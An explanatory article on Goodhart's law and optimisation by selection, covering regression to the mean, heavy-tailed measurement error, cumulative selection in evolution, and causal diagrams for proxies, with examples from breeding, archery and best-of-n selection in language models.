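# Selecting on a proxy when causes are unknown, in evolution and machine learning

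## What is optimisation by selection, and what does it leave unknown?

Optimisation by selection improves something by producing many candidates, scoring each on a single measure and keeping the best. In most uses, the survivors then serve as templates for a new batch, and the process repeats. Farmers have bred animals and crops this way for thousands of years, programmers use it on designs and software, and natural selection works similarly without anyone directing it. People can use the method without knowing why a good candidate is good, so it applies widely. But the measure usually stands in for something harder to observe, and a candidate can score well for reasons unrelated to what the person running the search wanted. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

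### The selection loop

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, treats most optimisation as a variant of one operation: choosing a high-scoring option from a space of options, given a function that scores each one. Selection does this by trial, in four steps.

1. Generate a set of candidates that differ from one another.
2. Score each candidate.
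3. Keep the best scorers and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors with some variation, and go back to step 2.

A dairy farmer who wants a more productive herd begins with cows that already differ. She records how many litres each cow gives in a year and breeds the better half to bulls whose daughters gave a lot of milk. Each calf inherits a reshuffled half of each parent's genes, so it resembles its parents without matching either. When the young cows start giving milk, she measures and chooses again.

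A genetic algorithm is a computer program that runs the same loop on strings of symbols. Suppose a delivery firm wants a short route through thirty towns. The program generates 200 random orderings of the towns, computes the length of each route and deletes all but the shortest 40. It replaces the deleted routes by splicing a stretch of one surviving route into another, and occasionally swaps two towns. After several hundred rounds, the routes are usually much shorter than any in the first batch. The program contains no explanation of why visiting the coastal towns one after another makes a route shorter.

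Developers of language models (programs that generate text) often use a shortened version called best-of-n, which omits step 4 because nothing is copied. The model writes n different answers, x₁ to xₙ, to the same question, an evaluator gives each a score M(xᵢ), and the user receives only the answer with the highest score. The evaluator may be a set of software tests, a person, or a reward model (a model trained on human judgements, whose score stands in for them).

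Some institutions also fit the description. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Donald Campbell (1969), an American psychologist with a long interest in evolution, urged governments to try out new social programmes, then retain, imitate, modify or discard them according to their apparent effect on "the multiple imperfect criteria available". Picciotto (2019), in *Donald T. Campbell’s Evolutionary Perspective and its Implications for Evaluation*, examines what Campbell's idea of blind variation and natural selection means for people who evaluate public programmes.

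### What the score leaves out

In all of these cases, the choice between candidates depends only on a number. Suppose three cows each give 9,000 litres of milk in a year. One has an udder that makes more milk from the same feed, another draws down her body reserves, and the third happened to graze the best field. A farmer who selects cows for breeding by yield alone will treat all three alike.

A careful breeder keeps a pedigree, and a programmer can log every route the program tried. These records show descent and scores, but they don't explain the scores. Finding out why a cow gives so much milk takes a different kind of work, such as feeding several cows the same ration and weighing them before and after. The features shared by the survivors of many rounds don't provide an explanation either, because some raised the score and others were inherited by accident, and the selection loop copies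 both.

Demski and Garrabrant write that, in theory, nobody understands how to optimise except by methods that look like "finding a bunch of stuff that we don't understand" and seeing whether it achieves the goal. This seems too strong as a general statement, because an engineer who knows the equations for a loaded beam can calculate the best thickness without testing any beams. The remark fits better where no such equations exist, as with milk yield or the quality of an essay, and these are the problems people use selection for.

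### Goal, proxy and cause

The goal is the quantity someone wants to increase or predict, and the proxy, or metric, is the measured quantity used to decide which candidates survive. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the goal as a function G(s) and the proxy as a function M(s), where s is a possible state of the system. A regulator who cannot observe G picks a threshold c and permits only states where M(s) ≥ c. Because this rule does not include G, G can influence which states are permitted only through any connection it has with M.

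People use proxies because they have to rank options on one scale in time to make a decision. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives the example of scientific journals, which would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but cannot because replication comes later. Money and labour are also limited, so a test can have only so many questions and a paper only so many reviewers. Sometimes people choose a proxy just because it is easy to measure. *Building less-flawed metrics* observes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and cites nutrition research, where investigators rely on what people report having eaten, which is easy to collect but inaccurate.

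How useful a proxy is depends on why it correlates with the goal. For example, a family that wants dry days for its picnics might consult a barometer. High air pressure pushes the needle up and also tends to bring clear skies, so a high reading predicts a dry day. The causal structure of a situation is the set of facts about which variables change which others, and people usually draw it as a diagram with arrows. Here, one arrow runs from air pressure to the needle and another from air pressure to the weather, but no arrow joins the needle and the weather. Air pressure is a confounder because it affects both the proxy and the goal, which makes them correlate although neither causes the other.

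Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of such a shared cause. If X is the cause, the metric and the goal are each X plus separate random noise:

M ~ Normal(X, σₘ²) and G ~ Normal(X, σ_g²).

Over all days, M and G rise and fall together because both depend on X, but among days with the same X they are uncorrelated. If the air pressure is the same on two afternoons and the needle stands slightly higher on one, the difference comes from a sticky mechanism and gives no information about rain.

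An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "Fair" intervenes on the proxy but does not change the weather. A family that picnics only on the days with the highest readings selects among days whose weather it does not affect, and it will stay drier than a family that picks its days at random. A proxy that causes nothing can therefore be good for selection. Manheim and Garrabrant, who sort Goodhart effects into four kinds, likewise separate failures that need only selection pressure from failures that arise when a regulator intervenes.

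The separation is less secure when each round of selection produces new candidates. Suppose the family chooses among barometers instead of days. It keeps the ones with the highest average reading, and a workshop copies them with small manufacturing differences. After enough rounds, the house may well be full of barometers whose needles stick at "Fair". A chance variation jammed one needle, that barometer scored well, and the workshop copied it. Nobody tampered with the barometers, but the result is much the same as if somebody had.

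### One-off and cumulative selection

One-off selection means picking the highest-scoring candidates from an existing set and using them as they are. Examples include best-of-n and Demski and Garrabrant's case of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The draft doesn't change anyone's height, and it can only yield players who were already in the pool. In cumulative selection, the chosen candidates become the source of the next set. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this as an important special case, in which the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next.

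A panel of 100 switches, scored by the number that are on, illustrates how much the copying adds. A random setting scores about 50, and the best of a million random settings typically scores about 74. Selection with copying starts from one random setting. Each round makes 100 copies of the current setting, flips one randomly chosen switch in each, and keeps the best copy, or the current setting if no copy beats it. On average, all 100 switches are on after about 51 rounds, or some 5,100 copies. One-off selection would need on the order of 10³⁰ random tries to reach that setting.

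Now suppose that the score is only a proxy for the goal. Ninety of the switches raise the goal by one unit when they are on, and the other ten lower it by five. Among random settings, the score and the goal correlate weakly (about 0.2), and the average value of the goal is 20. The loop turns on every switch and brings the goal to 40, so selection doubles the random average without any knowledge of the panel. Someone who knew which ten switches did harm would leave them off and reach 90. More rounds of selection would not help, because the score is already at its maximum.

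Repeated selection can build up only what is copied from one round to the next. The cow on the best field owes part of her milk yield to the grass, but her calves do not inherit the grass, so even ten generations of selection gain nothing from it. If part of her yield comes from an inherited tendency to draw on her body reserves, each generation of selection can strengthen that tendency a little.

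### The origin of Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart studied with Andrew Crockett whether the quantity of money predicted changes in output and prices. The relationship looked quite stable at first, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). In 1975 Goodhart drew the general conclusion that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an earlier version of which existed by May 1974. In the text reprinted as Campbell (2011), he wrote that the more a society uses an indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known phrasing in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: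 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Campbell and Strathern had in mind people who respond to being measured, but a selection loop can spoil a proxy without any such response, as with the jammed barometers. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose the term proxy failure for both situations. In their account, rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates a pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal, though the failure is often only partial. They also argue for a single underlying mechanism, which is harder to reconcile with Manheim and Garrabrant's four, but the term is useful for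 the outcome however many mechanisms produce it.

### Whose goal is at stake

In natural selection, organisms vary, some leave more descendants than others, and the offspring inherit part of the difference. No one set a goal for this process, such as health, complexity or the good of the species, so the number of descendants is not a score of progress towards one. A parasite that loses its eyes and gut while it multiplies has not failed at anything. Braganza reports that models of cultural evolution, which treat habits and techniques much as biologists treat genes, usually leave out purpose too, because selection runs the same way whatever purpose an observer has in mind. He concludes that one must posit a goal before one can conceive of Goodhart's law.

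The goal then has to belong to somebody. In the dairy herd, it belongs to the breeder, who wants a profitable farm and selects on litres of milk. If the yield rises but the vet's bills rise faster, selecting on litres has not served her goal, even though the genes behind the yield have spread. For the delivery routes, the goal is what the designer intended. The firm wanted fast deliveries, but the shortest route may run through the most congested streets.

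A forecast can be wrong even when the forecaster isn't trying to change anything. A biologist notices that the heavier birds in a population raise more chicks and predicts that the next generation will be heavier. If well-fed birds are both heavier and more fertile, and the extra weight comes from the food alone, the prediction will be wrong. The biologist's mistaken inference has no effect on how the birds reproduce.

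Signals between animals are harder to judge because two parties are involved. A female bird that chooses mates by their plumage is using it as a proxy for their condition. When biologists say she has an interest in healthy offspring, they mean only that such choices affect how many descendants she leaves, not that she has a plan. If males in poor condition start to grow bright feathers, plumage becomes a worse proxy for her, but those males leave more young than before, so whether anything has gone wrong depends on whether we consider the female or the males.

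People may disagree about the goal of a human institution. Braganza describes a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which research groups pass on their methods and competition selects on the number of publications. No simulated researcher changes a method in order to publish more, but less rigorous methods still come to dominate under most plausible circumstances, because they yield more papers and successful groups pass them on. This counts as a failure because the modellers took rigorous, replicable science as the goal, as most scientists would. But Braganza allows that an institution's declared purpose can be merely a public justification. A critic who thinks this of universities would say that a system that produces more and more papers is doing what its managers want.

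## Why does choosing the highest score also choose luck?

Suppose everyone agrees on the goal and the metric measures it directly, apart from some random error. For example, an archery club wants to send its most skilful archer to a tournament. The goal is skill, meaning the average an archer would score over many sessions, and the metric is her score in one session. Skill causes high scores, so choosing by score involves no mistake about causes. But wind, sleep and chance also affect the score on any one day, so the top scorer has probably had some luck.

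### Regression to the mean

We can write the metric as M = G + ε, where G is the goal and ε (epsilon) is noise that averages zero and is independent of G. We assume that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variances σ_G² and σ_ε². Variance measures spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. Because the goal and the noise are independent, the variance of M is σ_G² + σ_ε². To keep the algebra short, we measure skill and scores as deviations from the club's average.

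What skill should the club expect from an archer with a known score m? Take some fraction h of the score as the estimate of her skill. The error of this estimate is G − hM, and its covariance with the score (a measure of how far the two move together) is

Cov(G − hM, M) = σ_G² − h(σ_G² + σ_ε²).

This is zero when h = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²). With normal variables, zero covariance means that the error is independent of the score, so it averages zero whether the score is high or low. Therefore

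E[G | M = m] = hm.

In words, the expected goal is the metric's deviation from the average, multiplied by the goal's share of the variance.

If both variances are 1, h is one half. Skill and luck enter the formula for M in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The table gives the top scorer's expected values for different numbers of archers, calculated from the standard results for the largest of n normal draws.

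| Archers tried | Top score | Skill of top scorer | Luck of top scorer | Skill of the most skilful archer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner among 1,000 archers has about twice as much skill and twice as much luck as the winner among ten. The club therefore gains by trying more archers, even though half of the winning margin is luck however many it tries. It would do better if it could observe skill directly, since the most skilful of 1,000 archers has a skill of 3.2 and the top scorer only 2.3.

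When the winner shoots again, she keeps her skill but draws new luck, which averages zero. Her expected score falls from 4.6 to 2.3. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A coach might blame nerves for the drop, although nothing about the archer has changed.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a preprint on the economics of AI, applies the same model to picking the best of N candidates on a benchmark. For large N, the expected top score grows in proportion to √(2 ln N), so each further gain takes many more candidates. A fixed fraction of the gain, ρ², is genuine, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. For the archers, ρ is about 0.71, so half the gain is genuine. The preprint calls the rest "pure gaming", which is misleading because no candidate in the model does anything to raise its score.

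The session is a good way to find the finalists, but its scores rank them poorly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal noise, the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers tends to zero as the selected fraction shrinks, though very slowly. Among all members of the archery club, the correlation is 0.71, but within the top 1% it is about 0.30. It falls because the top scores lie close together, while those archers' luck still varies almost as much as it does across the whole club.

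### When the noise has heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the extreme values lie. Normal tails are thin, so an error more than six standard deviations above the average comes up only about once in a billion draws. But suppose the club's scorer occasionally adds a digit by mistake. Most errors are still small, but a few are enormous, and on a long enough list the scorer's mistakes take the top places. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which a tail is heavy if, for every t > 0, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x increases. This means that the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

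Selection helps only because better candidates are more likely to pass the threshold, and how much more likely depends on the tail of the noise. Suppose half the candidates have a goal value of 1 and half have a goal value of 0. To exceed a threshold of 6, a good candidate needs noise above 5, and a poor one needs noise above 6. The next table shows the percentage of passing candidates that are good.

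| Noise | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87% | 98% | 99.7% |
| Exponential, average 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, P(ε > x) = x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1 | 85% | 67% | 61% |

Good candidates need one unit less luck to pass, and with normal noise this advantage grows as the threshold rises. With exponential noise the advantage is constant, so a stricter threshold discards candidates without increasing the share of good ones. With power-law noise, an error above 6 is not much rarer than an error above 5, and the advantage shrinks as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 100, good candidates make up 51% of those who pass, barely more than in the original pool.

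El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential noise, the expected goal rises and then levels off. If the noise averages 1, it levels off at 0.58, not far above the unselected average of 0.5. With power-law noise, the expected goal rises and then falls back to its average without selection.

On the way down, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Power-law noise that exceeds a level x tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to x. Poor candidates need more noise to pass the threshold, so those who pass tend to overshoot it by more. In the power-law row of the table, good candidates who pass a threshold of 6 score 9.3 on average, while poor ones score 10.

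El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their results for a bounded goal to suggest a rough limit on selectivity. If the metric and the goal correlate at 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% may be harmful, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These numbers don't apply to every kind of noise. With normal noise, the goal never declines as selection gets stricter. When the goal and the noise both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the very highest scores mostly reflect high goal values. Even in one case where the noise had the thicker tail, a negative correlation appeared only when the selected fraction was about one in four million. For log-normal noise, their numerical calculations showed the goal rising, falling and then rising again to a better value, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable.

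Kwa and colleagues also assume that goal and noise are independent, but they cover a wider range of distributions. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected goal of the selected candidates returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises. If the noise has a tail thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

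Whether a metric's errors have heavy or light tails therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to check because the errors that decide the outcome are too rare to turn up in a small sample. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that AI developers cannot tell in advance how far a metric can be optimised before it fails. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that the overoptimisation other researchers have seen in such models arises because the error depends on the goal.

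Large errors can also come from a wrong assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what she has already seen. The goal was her satisfaction over 100 rounds, and the metric was the same calculation with the drift underestimated. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the program, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest metric scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the simulation is too simple to be evidence about real recommender systems, but it shows that the candidate with the highest metric can do very badly on the goal even when the two have a correlation of 0.8 across all candidates.

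### When the error depends on the goal

In the recommender simulation, a single setting of the program fixes both the goal and the error, so the two are not independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. As they raise the threshold on M, they track the expected value of G and the correlation between M and G among the candidates above it. The four regimes they define differ in their outcomes, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect differ in their causes.

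| Regime | Correlation among candidates above the threshold | Expected goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The maximum can be infinite. The archery club is in the benign regime, since skill keeps rising with the number of archers while the finalists' scores become less and less useful for telling who is better. Independent exponential noise with a bounded goal gives the weak regime. When the goal is heavy-tailed and the noise is light-tailed, there is no Goodhart effect.

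A year earlier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" and "weak" differently. They called the law strong when the correlation among top scorers turned negative, and weak when it was near zero. Power-law noise with a bounded goal is strong by their definitions but only weak by the newer ones, because the goal falls back to its average rather than its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first let the goal and the error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is larger than b, the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately

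E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With c = 0, this is the goal's share of the variance again. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the goal accounts for 80% of a high score when the error is independent, and for 70% when c is 0.3, because good candidates also tend to have errors that raise their scores. When c is −0.3, the expected goal is about 8% higher than the score, because the best candidates tend to have errors that lower their scores. These figures compare candidates with equal scores. If the club instead keeps a fixed fraction of its members, a positive covariance gives the better result, because it spreads the scores out along with the skill. In all three cases the goal grows without limit and the correlation among top scorers falls to zero, so the regime is benign.

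If a did not have to exceed b, the factor a + c could be negative, and selection would then lower the goal. But such a metric would be negatively correlated with the goal over the whole population, so probably nobody would adopt it.

The other case is in the strong regime. The goal has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so it cannot fall below zero. The error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for candidates whose goal value is close to zero. A candidate with a very high score therefore almost always has a huge error and is among the worst. The expected goal shrinks roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where m is the threshold, η is the smallest possible error and b now stands for the steepness of the error's tail. With η = 1 and b = 3, candidates above a threshold of 10 have an expected goal of about 0.01.

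A lighter tail (a larger b) makes the decline faster, which seems to contradict the earlier results. This happens because Majka and El-Mhamdi tie the error to the goal in such a way that, with a lighter tail, an error of a given size requires a goal value even closer to zero. The example proves that the strong regime is possible, but gives little evidence of how often real metrics fall into it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which the metric's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls without limit. Checking the error's average and spread would not reveal the problem.

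Light tails are not a complete safeguard either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The metric is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. A score of 10 could come from a candidate ten standard deviations above the average, or from a middling one with noise of a little over nine, which is less than five standard deviations of the noise. Both are rare, but the middling candidate is more likely by many orders of magnitude.

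Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal in this example as 0. The correct limit appears to be 1, because even among the noisy candidates, those near the top of the middling range pass most often. With either limit, the expected goal does not keep rising, although neither the goal nor the error has a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi's reassuring result therefore depends on the goal and the error being jointly normal, a stronger condition than both having light tails.

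A very high score can be a sign of an unreliable measurement. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) applies this idea to performance and ability. An investor who puts all her money into one risky company is more likely to top a yearly ranking than a slightly more skilful investor who spreads hers over fifty. The top of the ranking will therefore consist mostly of people who took large risks.

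### Selection over many generations

The results so far concern one-off selection. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026) analyse cumulative selection in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*. In their model, a population of N individuals reproduces asexually, and each generation goes through four steps.

1. Each of K parents produces N/K offspring, so the total is N.
2. Each offspring inherits its parent's genotype, which is a single number, plus a random mutation.
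3. Its phenotype, the number on which selection acts, is its genotype plus random noise.
4. The K offspring with the highest phenotypes become the next parents. They pass on their genotypes but not the noise.

The phenotype is the metric. The genotype is what a breeder wants to increase or a biologist wants to predict. Good pasture in the dairy herd is an example of noise.

Talyigás and colleagues measure the strength of selection by γ, where a population of N has K = N^γ parents. A smaller γ means stronger selection. In a population of 100,000, a γ of 0.75 gives about 5,600 parents, 0.5 gives 316, and 0.25 gives 18. A second quantity, μ, is the standard deviation of the mutations divided by that of the noise.

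In simulations with 100,000 individuals, the average genotype rose at a steady rate. As selection became stronger, this rate increased up to a point and then decreased. For very large populations with Laplace distributions (two exponential tails back to back), they derived the rate v at which a steadily advancing population improves, in units of log N per generation. With k standing for 1/μ rounded down to a whole number, adaptation is fastest at

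γ_c = (k / (k + 1)) × (1 − μ / (2 − kμ)).

When γ is above γ_c, the speed of adaptation is v = 1 − γ, so stronger selection (a smaller γ) increases it. When γ is below γ_c, v is proportional to γ, so stronger selection slows adaptation down.

Suppose the noise has three times the standard deviation of the mutations, so μ is 1/3. Then γ_c is 0.5, and the rate of adaptation equals γ below that point and 1 − γ above it. In a population of 100,000, the formula gives 316 as the best number of parents. Cutting that number to 18 or raising it to 5,600 halves the rate. The best selection strength is intermediate but still severe, since only 0.3% of the population reproduces. With noise ten times as large as the mutations, the formula gives about 12,000 parents, or 12%. If the noise is smaller than the mutations, there is no intermediate optimum, and the population adapts fastest when only a handful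 of individuals reproduce. These numbers are approximate, because real populations approach the theoretical limit very slowly as they grow.

Stronger selection slows adaptation because it loses the best genotypes. Suppose the best genotype among the offspring is 20 and the cut-off for phenotypes is 26. The only individual with that genotype needs noise of at least 6 to pass, which is unlikely. An individual with a genotype of 15 needs noise of at least 11, which is even less likely, but there may be thousands of them, so a few will pass. All the parents have been exceptionally lucky, and the best genotype is usually not among them. If the cut-off is 18, an individual with a genotype of 20 passes unless it is unlucky.

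Talyigás and colleagues call the stricter situation selection of the luckiest and the milder one selection of the fittest. As the population grows, the chance that the best genotype survives approaches zero under selection of the luckiest and one under selection of the fittest.

If an archery club holds only one contest, passing over its most skilful archer does little harm, because the winner is still much better than average. When noise is independent and has normal or exponential tails, making a single round of selection stricter never lowers the expected value of the goal. But the slowdown over many generations occurs with the same kinds of noise. Each generation's best genotype is the starting point for the next improvement, so when it is lost, later generations have to find it again by mutation. A breeder who looked at only one generation could easily miss the problem, because the selected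 parents may look excellent on average.

With heavy-tailed noise, selecting too strongly in a single round can return the goal to its unselected average, and in the strong regime can push it below that average. In the model of Talyigás and colleagues, the average genotype keeps rising even when the luckiest are selected, but more slowly than it would with more parents. They describe this as Goodhart's law, which is reasonable if the goal is fast improvement.

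Overly strong selection also reduces genetic diversity. Talyigás and colleagues measure diversity by the average number of generations back to the most recent common ancestor of two randomly chosen individuals. Under selection of the luckiest, they estimate this number at about 1/μ, whatever the population size. With μ just under 1/3, two individuals typically share an ancestor about three generations back, even in a population of millions. Under selection of the fittest, the number grows with log N, because the later population descends from a wider group of good genotypes than the few at the very top. These estimates rest on a comparison with a similar, exactly solvable model, and their general pattern matches the simulations.

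Under selection of the luckiest, reducing noise lowers diversity because selection picks out the same few good families more reliably. Once the noise is low enough for the population to cross into selection of the fittest, reducing it further increases diversity again. In simulations with ten million individuals and γ = 0.5, the turning point was close to the predicted μ of 1/3.

These results assume that the noise is independent of the genotype and that the tails of both the noise and the mutations decay at least exponentially, so they don't cover heavy-tailed noise. They also assume that population size is constant, every parent has the same number of offspring, and a single number represents the whole genotype. In the model, improvements never run out and are as common as harmful mutations of the same size. In real organisms, most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so good genotypes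 may be even harder to replace than in the model.

The formulas apply to Laplace distributions, but simulations with normal distributions gave a similar pattern. A version with sexual reproduction also has the two regimes. The step from a finite random population to the formulas is partly heuristic. *K-Branching Random Walk with Noisy Selection* (Desmarais, Schertzer and Talyigás, 2025) justifies this step rigorously for a closely related model, whose behavior also changes abruptly as selection becomes stronger.

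Talyigás and colleagues propose, but do not run, an experiment to test the prediction on living organisms. Researchers could make microbes swim through a tube towards nutrients and let only the fastest reproduce, varying the fraction selected across many populations. According to the model, if a microbe's performance in the tube depends more on chance than on new mutations, the populations under the strictest selection would not improve the fastest.

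## Why does it matter whether the metric causes the goal?

In the archery club, skill causes high scores, so the club can use scores to find archers who are already skilled. If it tried to improve its archers by moving the targets closer, every score would go up while everyone's skill stayed the same. Choosing candidates by a metric can work even when the metric doesn't cause the goal, but changing a candidate's metric helps only if it does.

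Statisticians mark an intervention with the do-operator, which the survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* explains. One-off selection depends on E[G | M = m], the expected goal among candidates whose metric happens to be m. Intervention depends on E[G | do(M = m)], the expected goal after someone has set the metric to m.

### Five causal diagrams

*Quantifying causal effects from observed data using quasi-intervention*, a medical paper, lists three basic junctions in causal diagrams: the chain (P → Q → R), the fork (P ← Q → R) and the collider (P → Q ← R). The table uses them to connect a metric and a goal in five ways. In every row, both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and all relationships are linear. The last two columns show how much the goal changes when someone selects candidates whose metric averages 1 higher, and when someone raises every candidate's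 metric by 1.

| Structure | Example | Selection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric → goal | Light in a greenhouse → tomato crop | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Goal → metric | Height → basketball skill | +0.6 | 0 |
| Metric ← X → goal | Barometer ← air pressure → dry day | +0.6 | 0 |
| Goal → X → metric | No fire → clear air → silent alarm | +0.6 | 0 |
| Goal → metric ← Y | Knowledge → exam mark ← leaked questions | +0.6 | 0 |

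Selecting on the metric has the same result in every row because it doesn't change the candidates. It only requires that the metric and the goal be correlated, whatever the reason. Intervening on the metric does change a candidate, so the effect on the goal depends on whether the metric causes it.

A grower with many greenhouses can get more tomatoes by planting in the brightest ones or by installing lamps in all of them, because light helps tomatoes grow. When the goal causes the metric instead, only selection works. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the essay in which Garrabrant first proposed four kinds of Goodhart effect, someone who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill and takes up basketball. Playing won't make them taller, though a basketball club would be a good place to find tall people. Pushing a barometer's needle to change the weather is a similar mistake, except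 that here the metric and the goal share a cause, air pressure. A learning algorithm made this mistake in a small experiment with a dog and a barometer in Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*.

When the goal affects the metric through an intermediate variable, changing that variable can improve the metric without improving the goal. For example, a landlord who wants buildings free of fire can treat a silent smoke alarm as a good sign. Putting out a fire clears the smoke and silences the alarm, but so does opening a window, which leaves the fire burning. If the metric instead affects the goal through an intermediate variable, improving the metric does help, provided each link in the chain works. Turning up a thermostat warms a room as long as the boiler works.

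Exam marks depend on leaked questions as well as on knowledge. For a university that admits the pupils with the highest marks, the leak is just another source of noise. But somebody can use the leak deliberately, unlike ordinary noise, because passing the questions round raises marks without teaching anyone anything. Measuring an extra cause like the leak also has a different effect from measuring a common cause. Among days with the same air pressure, the barometer is useless for forecasting, but among pupils who have seen the same number of questions, marks are a better guide to knowledge than they are among all pupils. If the leak accounts for half of the variance in marks that knowledge doesn't explain, the correlation between marks and knowledge rises from 0.6 to about 0.73.

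Real cases often mix these structures, and then selection and intervention can have opposite effects. Fire brigades send more engines to bigger fires, so the number of engines correlates with the amount of damage, even though the engines reduce the damage. An insurer looking for small claims among last year's fires will find most of them among the fires that got only one engine. But if the city sends only one engine to every fire, claims will go up.

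Even a metric that causes the goal can fail, because the action that raises it may also lower something else the goal depends on. *Constructing Goodhart* recommends drawing the causal diagram for an old story about Soviet nail factories. In the story, planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In a simplified diagram, the economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. More nails are worth more if their size and strength stay the same, so the arrow from number to value is real. But a factory with a tonne of steel can make 100,000 nails of ten grams or a million nails of one gram, and the million small ones may be worth nothing.

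People can also intervene on a common cause, which is often sensible. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose pupils take two correlated tests. She trains them in general test-taking skills, and their marks rise on both. The correlation between the tests is likely to fall, because the pupils now differ less in the skill that the tests share. Suppose this skill has a variance of 3 and each test adds independent noise with a variance of 1, so the correlation is 0.75. If the training helps the weakest pupils most and reduces the variance of the skill to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5. The pupils are better off, but each test now predicts the other less well. Training that helped every pupil equally would leave the correlation unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant's model leaves out this possibility because it sets the common cause to a single value for everyone.

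### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart effects into four kinds by how optimisation breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant's essay illustrates all four with basketball.

- Regressional effects arise because selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, whom the essay puts at 6′3″ (1.91 m).
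- Extremal effects arise when a very high value of the proxy occurs only in unusual circumstances. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), had a disorder of the pituitary gland and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal effects arise when someone intervenes on a proxy that doesn't cause the goal, like the person who plays basketball in order to grow.
- Adversarial effects arise when other agents have aims of their own. Players who hope for a professional contract may lie about their height.

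The top archer's luck is a regressional effect. Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest kind to overcome, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much to discount a high score. They find extremal effects more frightening because they may not show up under weak selection.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two groups. In the first, people have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases. Suppose the crop from a field is F − 0.05F², where F is the amount of fertiliser. Among fields with F between 0 and 2, the relationship is almost linear, so a buyer might reasonably look for the fields with the most fertiliser. But the crop peaks when F is 10 and falls to zero at 20. In the second group, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for.

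Garrabrant also gives an example in which the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, but every candidate must lie within a fixed distance of the average when the two are plotted against each other. Up to a point, candidates with a higher proxy also tend to have a higher goal. But with enough candidates, the one with the highest proxy lies at the edge of the allowed region, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is back at its average. If the correlation is 0.6 and the limit is 5, the expected goal peaks at about 2.1 when the proxy is near 3.9, then falls to 1.7 when the proxy is 4.5 and to zero when it is 5.

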